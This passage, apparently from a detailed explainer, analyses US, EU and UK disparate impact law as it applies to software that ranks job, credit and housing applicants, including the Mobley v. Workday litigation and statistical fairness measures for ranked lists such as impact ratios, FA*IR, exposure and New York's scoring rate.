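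### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

Title VII required a different approach because its disparate impact provision is in the statute. In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether her agency's interpretation of the provision was constitutional. The Office gives legal advice to the executive branch, whose agencies generally treat its opinions as binding, though courts can ignore them. On 9 June 2026, the Office concluded that the EEOC's interpretation was unconstitutional and that the statute would be constitutional only on a much narrower reading.

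The argument starts from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave an exam for promotions, and white firefighters did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office concludes that liability for disparate impact pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The government may not discriminate by race, and the Office argues that it may not pressure private employers into doing so either. Almost every hiring practice disadvantages some group, so the Office sees this pressure throughout hiring.

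The Office then applies the rule that lawyers should avoid reading a statute in a way that raises serious constitutional doubts if another reading is fairly possible. Its alternative reading treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, so a gap between groups would lead to liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest that the employer discriminated on purpose. The Supreme Court interpreted a provision of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way earlier in 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, and the Office relies on that decision throughout.

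Three corrections follow, one for each step of a Title VII case.

The first lowers the standard for business necessity. An employer would have to show only that its practice is a rational way of serving a valid purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are related to the job. That presumption would have favoured Duke Power's diploma rule and aptitude tests, which is hard to reconcile with the opinion's claim to apply *Griggs*. The Office answers that Duke Power's history and the timing of its tests suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company without relying on intent. Congress also stated in 1991 that it meant to codify business necessity as *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove* had defined it.

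The second correction concerns causation. From their first filing onwards, claimants would have to identify the specific practice and give facts showing that it caused the gap. Claimants have long had to prove causation, but applying the requirement strictly at the outset is harder on people ranked by software, because the employer or developer usually holds the evidence that would separate the score's effect from that of the recruiter's choices.

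The third would require every claimant to prove that the employer had an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. This is the hardest of the corrections to square with the text of Title VII, where the word "or" separates an unjustified practice from a refused alternative, so that either is enough. The Office treats evidence of an alternative as essential to any liability, so an employer with no justification at all could still win if the claimant couldn't design a better system. It adds that an alternative falls short if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. For the relevance of cost it cites *Wards Cove*, although Congress tied this step to the law as it stood the day before that decision. (The Office has a partial answer, because *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 opinion that four justices had joined.)

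The opinion's stronger argument is about incentives, but it doesn't show that the government must stop asking employers to justify their tests. Employers may well find it easier to close a gap by adjusting ranks by race than by finding out what caused it, and the Supreme Court gave a similar warning in 2015 when it recognised disparate impact in housing. But *Ricci* already makes it unlawful to discard results by race without strong evidence, and an employer can also respond to a gap by dropping a criterion that predicts nothing.

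The opinion doesn't address age discrimination, because the Constitution gives age less protection than race. It accepts group statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. It also states that disparate impact law protects white people and men on the same terms as everyone else, so an employer that checks whether women fall behind also needs to check whether men do.

### What the agencies can and cannot repeal

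The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers how to show that a selection procedure measures what the job requires, are still in force. The law firm Ogletree reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to publish their rescission in November, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission went to the White House for review in October.

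Four agencies adopted the guidelines together, and under the EEOC's plan, the other agencies decide for themselves. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules, citing the Office of Legal Counsel. The change took effect on 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures and that the practical effect on private employers is limited.

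Ogletree points out that rescission would deprive employers of the guidelines' accepted method for proving business necessity, though they would still have to prove it. Courts may keep applying the guidelines' principles anyway. A separate proposal would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer that stopped keeping these records could no longer compute its selection rates for each group.

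The EEOC has withdrawn other guidance outright. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that since 6 July employers can no longer defend a preference for a protected group by citing good-faith reliance on the agency's 1979 guidelines. In October the agency revoked its advice on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. That advice no longer applies to a ranking tool that marks people down for a criminal record, but a Black applicant can still challenge the tool under the statute.

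The EEOC filed about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September, a similar number to the year before (Littler, 2026). In 2025 and 2026, however, the federal government changed which cases it will bring. Title VII still contains the three-step test, individuals can still sue under the statute, and the states apply their own laws.

The legal basis for disparate impact claims is less secure in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. Lenders took the doctrine from Regulation B, which implements the Act, and from the official commentary, which described an "effects test". In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to state that the Act doesn't authorise this test. A lender needs to check the version of Regulation B that applied on the date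 of each decision, as well as state law, which the Bureau can't change.

Disparate impact claims have firmer support in housing, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to remove its regulation on discriminatory effects and leave the matter to the courts. Without the regulation, a tenant whom a screening score ranks too low would still have a claim, but she would lose a settled description of what each side must prove.

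### Mobley v. Workday

Much of this law still operates without federal help, as the leading private suit over ranking software shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring tools and that all of them rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026) that some rejections allegedly came within hours. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed disparate impact claims to go ahead.

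Workday had not considered hiring Mobley for itself, so his lawyers needed another way to bring it under the statutes. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), they sued it as an "agent" of the employers, and the court accepted this theory in July 2024. The ruling only let the claims proceed, but it gave developers reason to worry, since one developer may act as agent for thousands of employers at once.

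California law may reach further. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed because the applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that an agent under that Act is liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. They warn that the Act could therefore cover a California developer even when the applicants live and apply for jobs in other states.

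The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action, reasoning that they were challenging one policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Workday later argued that federal age law lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held this, as HR Dive notes, but Judge Lin disagreed. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the disagreement between courts will last for some time.

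On 14 September the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The lawsuit concerns three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence they ever scored most of the people in the collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

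Workday also says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. If that is right, thousands of people have joined an age claim for which nobody has yet computed an impact ratio. The tools may still be unfair, but the claimants have to prove it.

Workday makes a weaker argument when it says the applicants were rejected or heard nothing both from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not. The applicants cite testimony that Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. At that rate, most people would be rejected or hear nothing whether or not the employer used a challenged feature. A useful test would compare how the features scored different groups applying for the same jobs.

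Workday has results from testing its tools for bias, but in June Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects those results from disclosure. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether any of the tools disadvantages a protected group.

### California, New Jersey and Illinois

States have filled some of the gaps left by federal agencies, each with different rules. California's civil rights regulator amended its employment regulations, effective 1 October 2025, to make clear that existing bans on discrimination cover automated decision systems, including software that screens, scores or ranks applicants. Employers must keep the related data for four years. The regulations don't require employers to test for bias, but they make testing relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defence, including how recent and thorough it was, what it found and how the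 employer responded.

Companies that test under legal privilege, as Workday did, therefore face a difficult choice. They will probably have to disclose the results to get credit for careful testing, but if they keep the results secret, they may appear to have no evidence of it. A test that found a large gap and led to no change would hurt the company's defense in court.

New Jersey took the most direct approach when its Division on Civil Rights adopted general rules on disparate impact. They took effect on 15 December 2025, five days after the Justice Department dropped its Title VI rules. The New Jersey rules apply to employment, housing, credit and businesses open to the public, whether or not a computer is involved, and include automated hiring tools as an example of a practice that can have a disparate impact. A lender in New Jersey can therefore be liable for disparate impact under state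 law, whatever happens to Regulation B.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting workers to discrimination, including in recruitment and hiring. They must also tell people when they use AI for these purposes. The amendment doesn't mention a business necessity defence. Illinois courts may well read one into the word "discrimination", but employers can't count on that yet.

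The amendment also forbids using postcodes (zip codes) as a proxy for protected groups. Suppose the Illinois retailer's software gives applicants extra points for living near the warehouse, on the theory that people with short commutes stay longer. If the nearby neighbourhoods are mostly white, the retailer has to work out whether it is measuring distance or using the postcode as a stand-in for race. Comparing selection rates would alert the retailer to the problem but wouldn't settle the legal question, which depends on how the model uses the postcode.

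### The European Union's two layers

In the EU, the equality directives define when a ranking discriminates, and the AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for companies before and while they use one. The directives bind companies through national law, and the characteristics they protect vary by sector. In employment, they cover all six characteristics in the table. Outside employment, EU law covers race and sex but not age, religion, disability or sexual orientation, although many member states protect more characteristics. A bank whose formula for ranking loan applicants disadvantages people over 60 may therefore break national law without breaking either directive on goods and services.

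In the EU, if claimants establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), men at a Danish company earned on average about 7% more than women in the same pay grades, and its system of individual supplements was so opaque that nobody could tell why. The Court of Justice held that, because of this opacity, the difference in averages was enough to require the company to prove that its system didn't discriminate. A claimant might plausibly argue that a ranking model is opaque too.

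A rejected applicant who wants to compare group averages may need data that the employer does not have to disclose. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, was turned down twice for the same software job in Germany and asked to see the successful candidate's file. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2012 that she had no right to it, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as part of the evidence of discrimination.

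The AI Act should produce more of this evidence. It classes as high-risk the systems that filter or evaluate job applicants, target job advertisements or assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles bear most directly on fairness:

- Article 10 applies to developers, whom the Act calls providers. They must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the people on whom the deployer will use the system.
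- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider must limit feedback loops, such as a hiring tool that learns from recruiters who mostly clicked on the candidates it had ranked first.
- Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, including which groups the system may harm and what they will do if the harm occurs. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is exempt.

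None of these provisions specifies a fairness metric or a permitted gap between groups. Article 10 relies on the concept of prohibited discrimination in the equality directives, which set no threshold either. The accuracy required by Article 15 can't substitute for a fairness metric, because a tool can be right about 90% of applicants overall but much less often about a small group.

A company that examined its data as Article 10 of the AI Act requires can still lose a discrimination case if its ranking puts women at an unjustified disadvantage, and one that skipped the examination breaks the Act even if its ranking is fair. Article 77 connects the two layers by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can include equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires. Someone in Meister's position could then ask an equality body to look at records that she can't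 see herself.

European standards bodies are working on the missing detail. Their draft standard prEN 18283 sets out concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act it covers. The presumption doesn't extend to the equality directives, so following even a finished standard wouldn't show that a company's ranking is lawful. The standard could still give providers and regulators a common way to measure and record bias, which would make their results comparable.

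The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date for hiring, credit and similar systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The equality directives already apply, so an employer in Paris or Warsaw that ranks applicants with software can face an indirect discrimination claim today, a year before its supplier has to examine the training data.

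### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its Equality Act 2010 after leaving the EU, and the Act treats indirect discrimination much as the EU directives do. It applies to services as well as jobs, so it covers age discrimination in lending to some extent, but financial companies may use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant and reasonable information.

British law also requires less proof of causation than the Office of Legal Counsel does. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills assessment before they could seek promotion. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody could explain the difference. The Supreme Court held that claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did. This helps people challenging ranking models, because they may be able to show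 that a score disadvantages their group before anyone can explain how the model produced it.

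## Choosing what to measure in a ranked list

Disparate impact law compares selection rates. That suits a test like Duke Power's, which each worker either passed or failed, but a ranking selects nobody until someone acts on it. One recruiter might call the first ten people on a list, and another might read a hundred profiles and call seven. Before computing an impact ratio, an auditor has to decide what counts as a favourable outcome, such as a place in the top-k, a score above the median, a share of the reader's attention, a place above a comparable person from another group, or an actual call or job offer. Her choice can change the result for the same list.

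### One list at three cut-offs

Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 applicants, 120 men and 80 women.

| Cut-off | Men | Women | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 15 | 5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0.50 |
| Top 50 | 32 | 18 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 0.84 |
| Top 100 | 62 | 38 | 51.7% | 47.5% | 0.92 |

Women make up 40% of the applicants but only a quarter of the top 20, so the list fails the four-fifths rule at that cutoff. With the same scores, it passes at 50 and 100. Women make up a larger share of the candidates ranked below 20, but a place that low may not help them.

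The proportion of women a recruiter sees can depend on how far down the list they read. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, collected search results from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. In a search for economists, women held 10% of the top 10 places and 27% of the top 40. In a search for market research analysts, they held 80% of the top 10 and 57% of the top 40.

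Whether a candidate makes the top k is the outcome closest to existing law, because the answer is yes or no, as with a pass mark. This measure works best when the employer has a fixed practice, such as interviewing the first 20. Such an employer can't defend its list by citing the ratio of 0.92 at place 100. A claimant who cites the ratio of 0.50 at place 20 has a similar problem if recruiters normally read 50 profiles. The useful evidence is a record of how far down the list recruiters actually read.

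Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, combine many cut-offs instead of picking one. At every tenth place, they take the difference between the protected group's share of the list so far and its share of all candidates. They divide each difference by the logarithm of the place, so that earlier differences count for more, then add them up and rescale the sum to run from 0 to 1. In the example, the difference is 15 percentage points at place 20, 4 at place 50 and 2 at place 100.

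A single total is convenient for comparing two versions of a model. It's less useful in a legal dispute, because it doesn't correspond to anyone's chance of an interview. It also ignores the direction of each difference, so a list that favours women can get the same total as one that favours men.

### Hires and Connecticut v. Teal

Counting hires measures the outcome applicants want and avoids guessing how far down the list the recruiter read. But a fair final result can hide an unfair earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fair final result doesn't excuse discrimination at an earlier stage.

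Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep those jobs, they first had to pass a written test. About 54% of the 48 Black candidates passed, which was roughly 68% of the pass rate for the 259 white candidates. All four employees failed, and they sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed. It considered their past performance, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme. It promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates.

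At the U.S. Supreme Court, the state's lawyer argued that the process as a whole had no adverse impact on Black candidates, though one component did. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines included this "bottom-line" defence, and most of the federal courts that had considered it had accepted it, according to Lasker (1990), in *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense*. The justices rejected it five to four. Title VII forbids employers to deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race, and the majority reasoned that promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded.

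Justice Powell reasonably argued in his dissent that claimants prove disparate impact with group figures, so it seems odd to forbid the employer to answer with group figures too. He also predicted that employers could escape the ruling by making a test one part of an overall decision instead of requiring applicants to pass it separately.

Many ranking systems already use the score as one factor among several. But the score becomes a barrier when the recruiter considers only candidates above a certain rank. Suppose the employer in the example interviews only the top 20 and then hires six men and four women. That is 5% of each group, so the final impact ratio is 1.00. Even so, the ranking kept 75 women from being interviewed, and under *Teal* any of them could challenge it. The employer could still defend the ranking as job related. If the recruiter had read all 200 profiles and treated the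 score as a hint, it would be harder to call the score a barrier, and it would be more natural to compare hires.

Measuring only the top-k has the opposite weakness, because an employer could interview 15 men and 5 women and hire none of the women. An audit therefore needs figures for each stage where people drop out. After the ranking itself, contacts are often the most useful stage to measure, because a platform can log every message a recruiter sends and there are more contacts than hires. If one job had gone to a man instead of a woman, making the hires seven men and three women rather than six and four, the final ratio would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.64.

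### Testing every prefix

FA\*IR, the method that Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues built, deals with the choice of cut-off by testing every prefix of the list: the first place, the first two places, and so on up to k. The user sets a minimum proportion p for the protected group. The test then imagines filling each place by tossing a weighted coin that lands on "woman" with probability p. The chance that k tosses produce x women or fewer is

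F(x; k, p) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to x

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j places out of k. The list passes at place k if this chance is greater than a threshold α.

In the example, women are 40% of the applicants, so p = 0.4, and α is set to 0.1. In the first 20 places, the coin would produce five women or fewer about 12.6% of the time and four or fewer about 5.1% of the time, so the test requires at least five. The list has exactly five, so it passes the test at the same place where it fails the four-fifths rule. The two results are compatible because the impact ratio of 0.50 measures the size of the gap, while the binomial test checks whether chance alone could plausibly have produced it.

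A list must also pass at places before 20. With the same p and α, it needs at least one woman in the first 5 places, two in the first 9, three in the first 12, four in the first 15 and all five by place 18. A top 20 that began with ten men would fail even if it contained five women. Two of the XING lists failed because they had too few women near the top. The list for copywriters had no woman until seventh place, and the list for economists had a woman in first place but no other in the top ten.

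Testing many prefixes makes a fair list more likely to fail at least once by chance, so FA\*IR lowers α to compensate. For a list of 100 with p = 0.4, the corrected α is about 0.022, and four women in the top 20 would then be enough.

The result depends heavily on p, which the user has to choose. Setting p to women's share of the applicants makes the test a version of demographic parity. If the employer aimed for equal numbers and set p to 0.5, the first 20 places would have to include at least seven women, and the list would fail. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues suggest taking p from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, citing Spain's rule that women must be at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts. Neither Title VII nor the EU equality directives contain a general minimum of this kind. The method also assumes that the user already knows the original ranking rests on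 inappropriate grounds, which is usually what a court has to decide.

The coin also has a technical flaw, because its odds stay the same regardless of who is already on the list. If the top 20 contains five women, 75 of the remaining 180 applicants are women, so a random draw for place 21 would pick a woman with probability 41.7%, not 40%. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with draws from the actual pool without putting anyone back, so the number of women drawn follows a hypergeometric distribution.

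The change makes little difference near the top of a long list. At place 20 of the example, both versions require five women when α is 0.1. At place 100, the version that draws from the pool requires 36 and the coin version requires 34, and the list passes both with 38. The difference tends to matter once the cut-off is beyond about a tenth of the pool, or when the protected group is very small.

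Cartier van Dissel and colleagues also tested the bottom of the list. A university had ranked one group of students by grades, and all the women appeared in roughly the first 70% of places, with only men below. Their method flagged this ranking as unfair, while the coin version did not. The order at the bottom can matter a lot for a waiting list, though it rarely matters for interviews.

### Exposure

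A top-k measure treats first place and twentieth as equally good. Exposure metrics instead weight each place by the attention it is likely to receive. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses the formula from the first section, 1/log₂(1 + position), which falls from 1 in first place to 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. A group's exposure is the average weight of its members' places, and dividing one group's exposure by the other's gives a ratio similar to the impact ratio.

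In a separate list of ten people, men hold places 1 to 5 and women hold places 6 to 10, an arrangement Yang and Stoyanovich use as an extreme case. The impact ratio is 1.00 at k = 10, since each group has five places in the top ten, but zero at k = 5, since the top five are all men. The men's average weight is 0.59 and the women's is 0.32, so the ratio of women's exposure to men's is 0.54. If readers lose interest gradually, this exposure ratio describes the women's position better than either impact ratio.

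The formula is a convention, though, and it can be badly wrong about a particular group of readers. The weight it gives each place falls steeply at first and then hardly at all, so in a list of 200 the top 20 places get only about a fifth of the total attention. If men and women in the 200-applicant example are evenly mixed within each stretch between the cut-offs, women's exposure over the whole list is about 0.93 of men's. For a recruiter who interviews the top 20 and ignores everyone else, the right figure is 0.50.

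An auditor can fix this by changing the weights. If every place in the top 20 has a weight of 1 and every later place has a weight of 0, a group's average exposure is its selection rate, and the exposure ratio becomes the impact ratio at k = 20. In this sense, the impact ratio is an exposure metric that assumes readers stop exactly at the cutoff. Singh and Joachims note that a platform can also estimate the weights by experiment. It could, for example, swap results between places and observe how clicks change.

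It's less clear that a court would treat lost attention as a legal disadvantage. *Teal* helps claimants because the majority read Title VII as protecting opportunities as well as jobs. Recruiters can't call someone they never see. In the EU, claimants might not need hiring figures. In both the US and the EU, a claimant would have a stronger case with evidence of how the employer's recruiters read the list than with a textbook formula for attention.

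Computer scientists sometimes make assumptions that don't match the law. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, reasonably interpret disparate impact in a ranking as a difference in exposure. But the measure they train their model to reduce counts a gap only when the group they designate as protected has less exposure. If that group were women, and women had twice the exposure of men, the measure would be zero, even though men could still bring a claim under Title VII.

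### Exposure in proportion to merit

Equal exposure ignores qualifications. Singh and Joachims imagine three men whom about 80% of employers would consider relevant and three women whom almost no employer would. Equal exposure would still give roughly every second place to someone unsuitable. They therefore offer another condition, under which each group's exposure is proportional to its average merit:

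exposure of group a / merit of group a = exposure of group b / merit of group b

"Fairness of Exposure in Rankings" uses an example of six software engineers to argue for exposure proportional to relevance. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by score puts all the men first. The women's average score is only 4% lower than the men's, but they get 45% less exposure under the paper's logarithmic formula. (The paper gives 30%, which doesn't match its own formula.) Proportional exposure would give the women about 96% of the men's exposure.

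No single order of six people achieves that, so Singh and Joachims compute several orders and show different ones to different employers, in proportions that produce the right average. An applicant's place then depends partly on luck. That may be acceptable when the scores are nearly tied, since a difference of 0.01 is a poor reason for employers to see one person and miss another.

This condition is closer to disparate impact law than equal exposure is, because the law accepts a gap if the employer can justify it. But it only works if the merit score is trustworthy. In the engineers' case, an applicant's relevance is the share of employers who find that applicant relevant. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the women's slightly lower scores might come from bias among 3% of employers, but they set that problem aside. If so, a ranking that reproduces this bias would count as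 fair under proportional exposure. They also assume that each person's true relevance is known, while a real system has only a model's estimate. An auditor who used medical costs as "merit" in the health-care tool discussed earlier would have approved of giving Black patients less help.

When each group's exposure is supposed to be proportional to its average score, the result depends on where the scale's zero is. If men average 60 points and women 40, women should have two-thirds of men's exposure. If the software company adds 100 points to everybody's score, the order of the list stays the same, but the averages become 160 and 140, and women should have 88% of men's exposure. A probability of doing the job well avoids this problem because it has a meaningful zero, but many commercial scores do not have one.

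Singh and Joachims's names for their constraints can also mislead. They call proportional exposure a "disparate treatment" constraint, but a ranking could satisfy it and still be disparate treatment in the legal sense if the employer had used sex to build it. Their "disparate impact" constraint requires each group's average estimated chance of a click to be proportional to the group's merit. They estimate each person's chance by multiplying exposure by relevance. This estimate is a prediction of contact, so an employer with real records of contacts should use those instead.

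### Pairwise order

Pairwise measures require neither a cut-off nor a theory of attention. The simplest is the share of all possible pairs of one woman and one man in which the woman ranks higher. If sex has no bearing on the order, that share should be about half. In the university example from the first section, the woman ranks higher in only four of the 16 pairs, even though the top six places satisfy demographic parity.

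That count takes no account of qualifications. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, describe a version that does: a ranking should not systematically place members of a disadvantaged group below less-qualified members of an advantaged one. An auditor could test this with records of job performance. She would take pairs of one man and one woman in which only one of them did the job well, and check how often the software had ranked the better worker first. The share should be the same whether the better worker is the woman or the man:

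P(woman above man | only she is good) = P(man above woman | only he is good)

This applies equal opportunity to pairs, so it also needs a trustworthy measure of outcomes. An employer also has performance records only for the people it hired, so the comparison leaves out anyone who wasn't hired because they ranked low.

Lawyers will know pairwise comparisons from direct discrimination cases, but as an overall measure, the pairwise count gives too much weight to the bottom of the list. The 200-applicant example contains 9,600 pairs of a man and a woman. Swapping a man in first place with a woman in second changes one of those pairs, and so does swapping a man in place 199 with a woman in place 200, but only the first swap is likely to affect anyone's career.

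### New York's scoring rate

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, many of which produce a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out the calculations for every employer. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares "scoring rates". A scoring rate is the rate at which people in a category receive a score "above the sample's median score", as quoted in Mufson, Moss and Lamm's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023).

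The auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that the auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The method needs no information about how each employer uses the scores, so a software company can use it even if its customers all have different cut-offs. It also works equally well for a tool that scores from 0 to 1 and one that scores from 0 to 1,000. DCWP's first draft compared average scores, which a few extreme values can distort. Using the median avoids that problem.

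But comparing people above the median is the same as setting k to half the applicants. If nobody in the 200-applicant example is tied at the median, 62 men and 38 women score above it, and the employer reports a ratio of 0.92. Yet it may be interviewing only 20 people, with women interviewed at half the rate of men. Half is an unrealistic cut-off for most jobs, as the application figures in the Workday case suggest.

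Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in detail in *Local Law 144*. They work for Holistic AI, a company that sells AI audits, so they have some commercial interest in what the rules require, but anyone can check their arithmetic. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but their standard deviations are 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the scoring rates are identical. About 5% of the first group and 24% of the second score above 60, which gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.20. An employer who wanted only high scorers would hire almost entirely from the second group and still have a perfect audit result.

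Filippi and colleagues also examined scores from a recruitment company for 77,460 candidates. The company had trained ten models and rejected anyone who scored below 50 out of 100, so the researchers could compare New York's median-based measure with the company's actual cut-off. They did this by sex and by ethnicity for each model, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, some group's ratio fell below 0.8 on one measure but not the other, and in three of those four, it did so only at the company's cut-off. For people of two or more ethnicities, one model had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the company's cut-off.

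This is weaker evidence than the invented examples suggest. The measures agreed in 16 of 20 cases, and one of the three misses was the difference between 0.800 and 0.786. However, the company's cut-off was in the middle of its scale, where a median should do best. An employer who took only the top tenth would be a harder test of the median.

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other reports the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both detect the differences in their examples. But if every cut-off counts equally, half of the result comes from cut-offs that would accept more than half of the applicants, and few employers accept that many. They recognise that the remedy is to give more weight to the cut-offs employers are likely to use, and that an auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it.

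### Matching the measure to the use

A fairness metric for a ranked list should measure the outcome of how people actually use the list, at the point where candidates gain or lose a chance.

| How people use the list | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The employer interviews a fixed number from the top | Impact ratio at that number |
| The employer sets a pass mark | Impact ratio at that mark |
| Recruiters read down from the top and stop at different points | Exposure, with weights taken from their own reading or clicking |
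| Recruiters read every profile and treat the score as one factor | Contacts and hires, with the score's influence examined separately |
| Vacancies come up one at a time from a waiting list | Every prefix of the list, or pairwise order |
| A software company doesn't know what its customers do | Impact ratios at several realistic cut-offs |

Whichever row applies, *Teal* is a reason to also compute figures for each later stage, and not to treat a good figure at one stage as making up for a bad figure at another.

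The auditor should choose the measure before seeing any results. Someone who computes every measure first can nearly always find one that passes. For the 200-applicant list, the results are 0.50, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.93. Records of past searches are the best guide to which measure to use, and the auditor should check them again when hiring habits change. If the employer in the example began interviewing 50 people instead of 20, its impact ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.84 without any change to the software.

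## Deciding whether a gap is large and reliable enough

In the 200-applicant example, women reached the top 20 at half the rate of men, but that figure is based on only five women and 15 men. Before an employer has to justify its ranking, someone has to decide whether the gap is big enough to matter and whether it could easily be due to chance. US agencies start with a rule of thumb about the size of the gap. US courts usually want a significance test as well, and EU courts have no fixed method.

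### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with other federal agencies and now plans to rescind. Under 29 CFR 1607.4(D), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact is the guidelines' term for a gap that the employer has to justify. The agencies generally don't treat a rate above four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

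There are exceptions in both directions. The agencies may find adverse impact in a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. They may disregard a larger gap if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a recruiting drive brought in unusual candidates. If an employer has kept no records and a group is underrepresented in its workforce compared with the local labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

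A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact but doesn't prove it, and adverse impact is still possible when the ratio is higher. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* explains that the four-fifths rule is "not intended as a legal definition" and helps the agencies concentrate on serious discrepancies. In one example, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, which gives a ratio of 0.94. But the agencies would treat this as adverse impact because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

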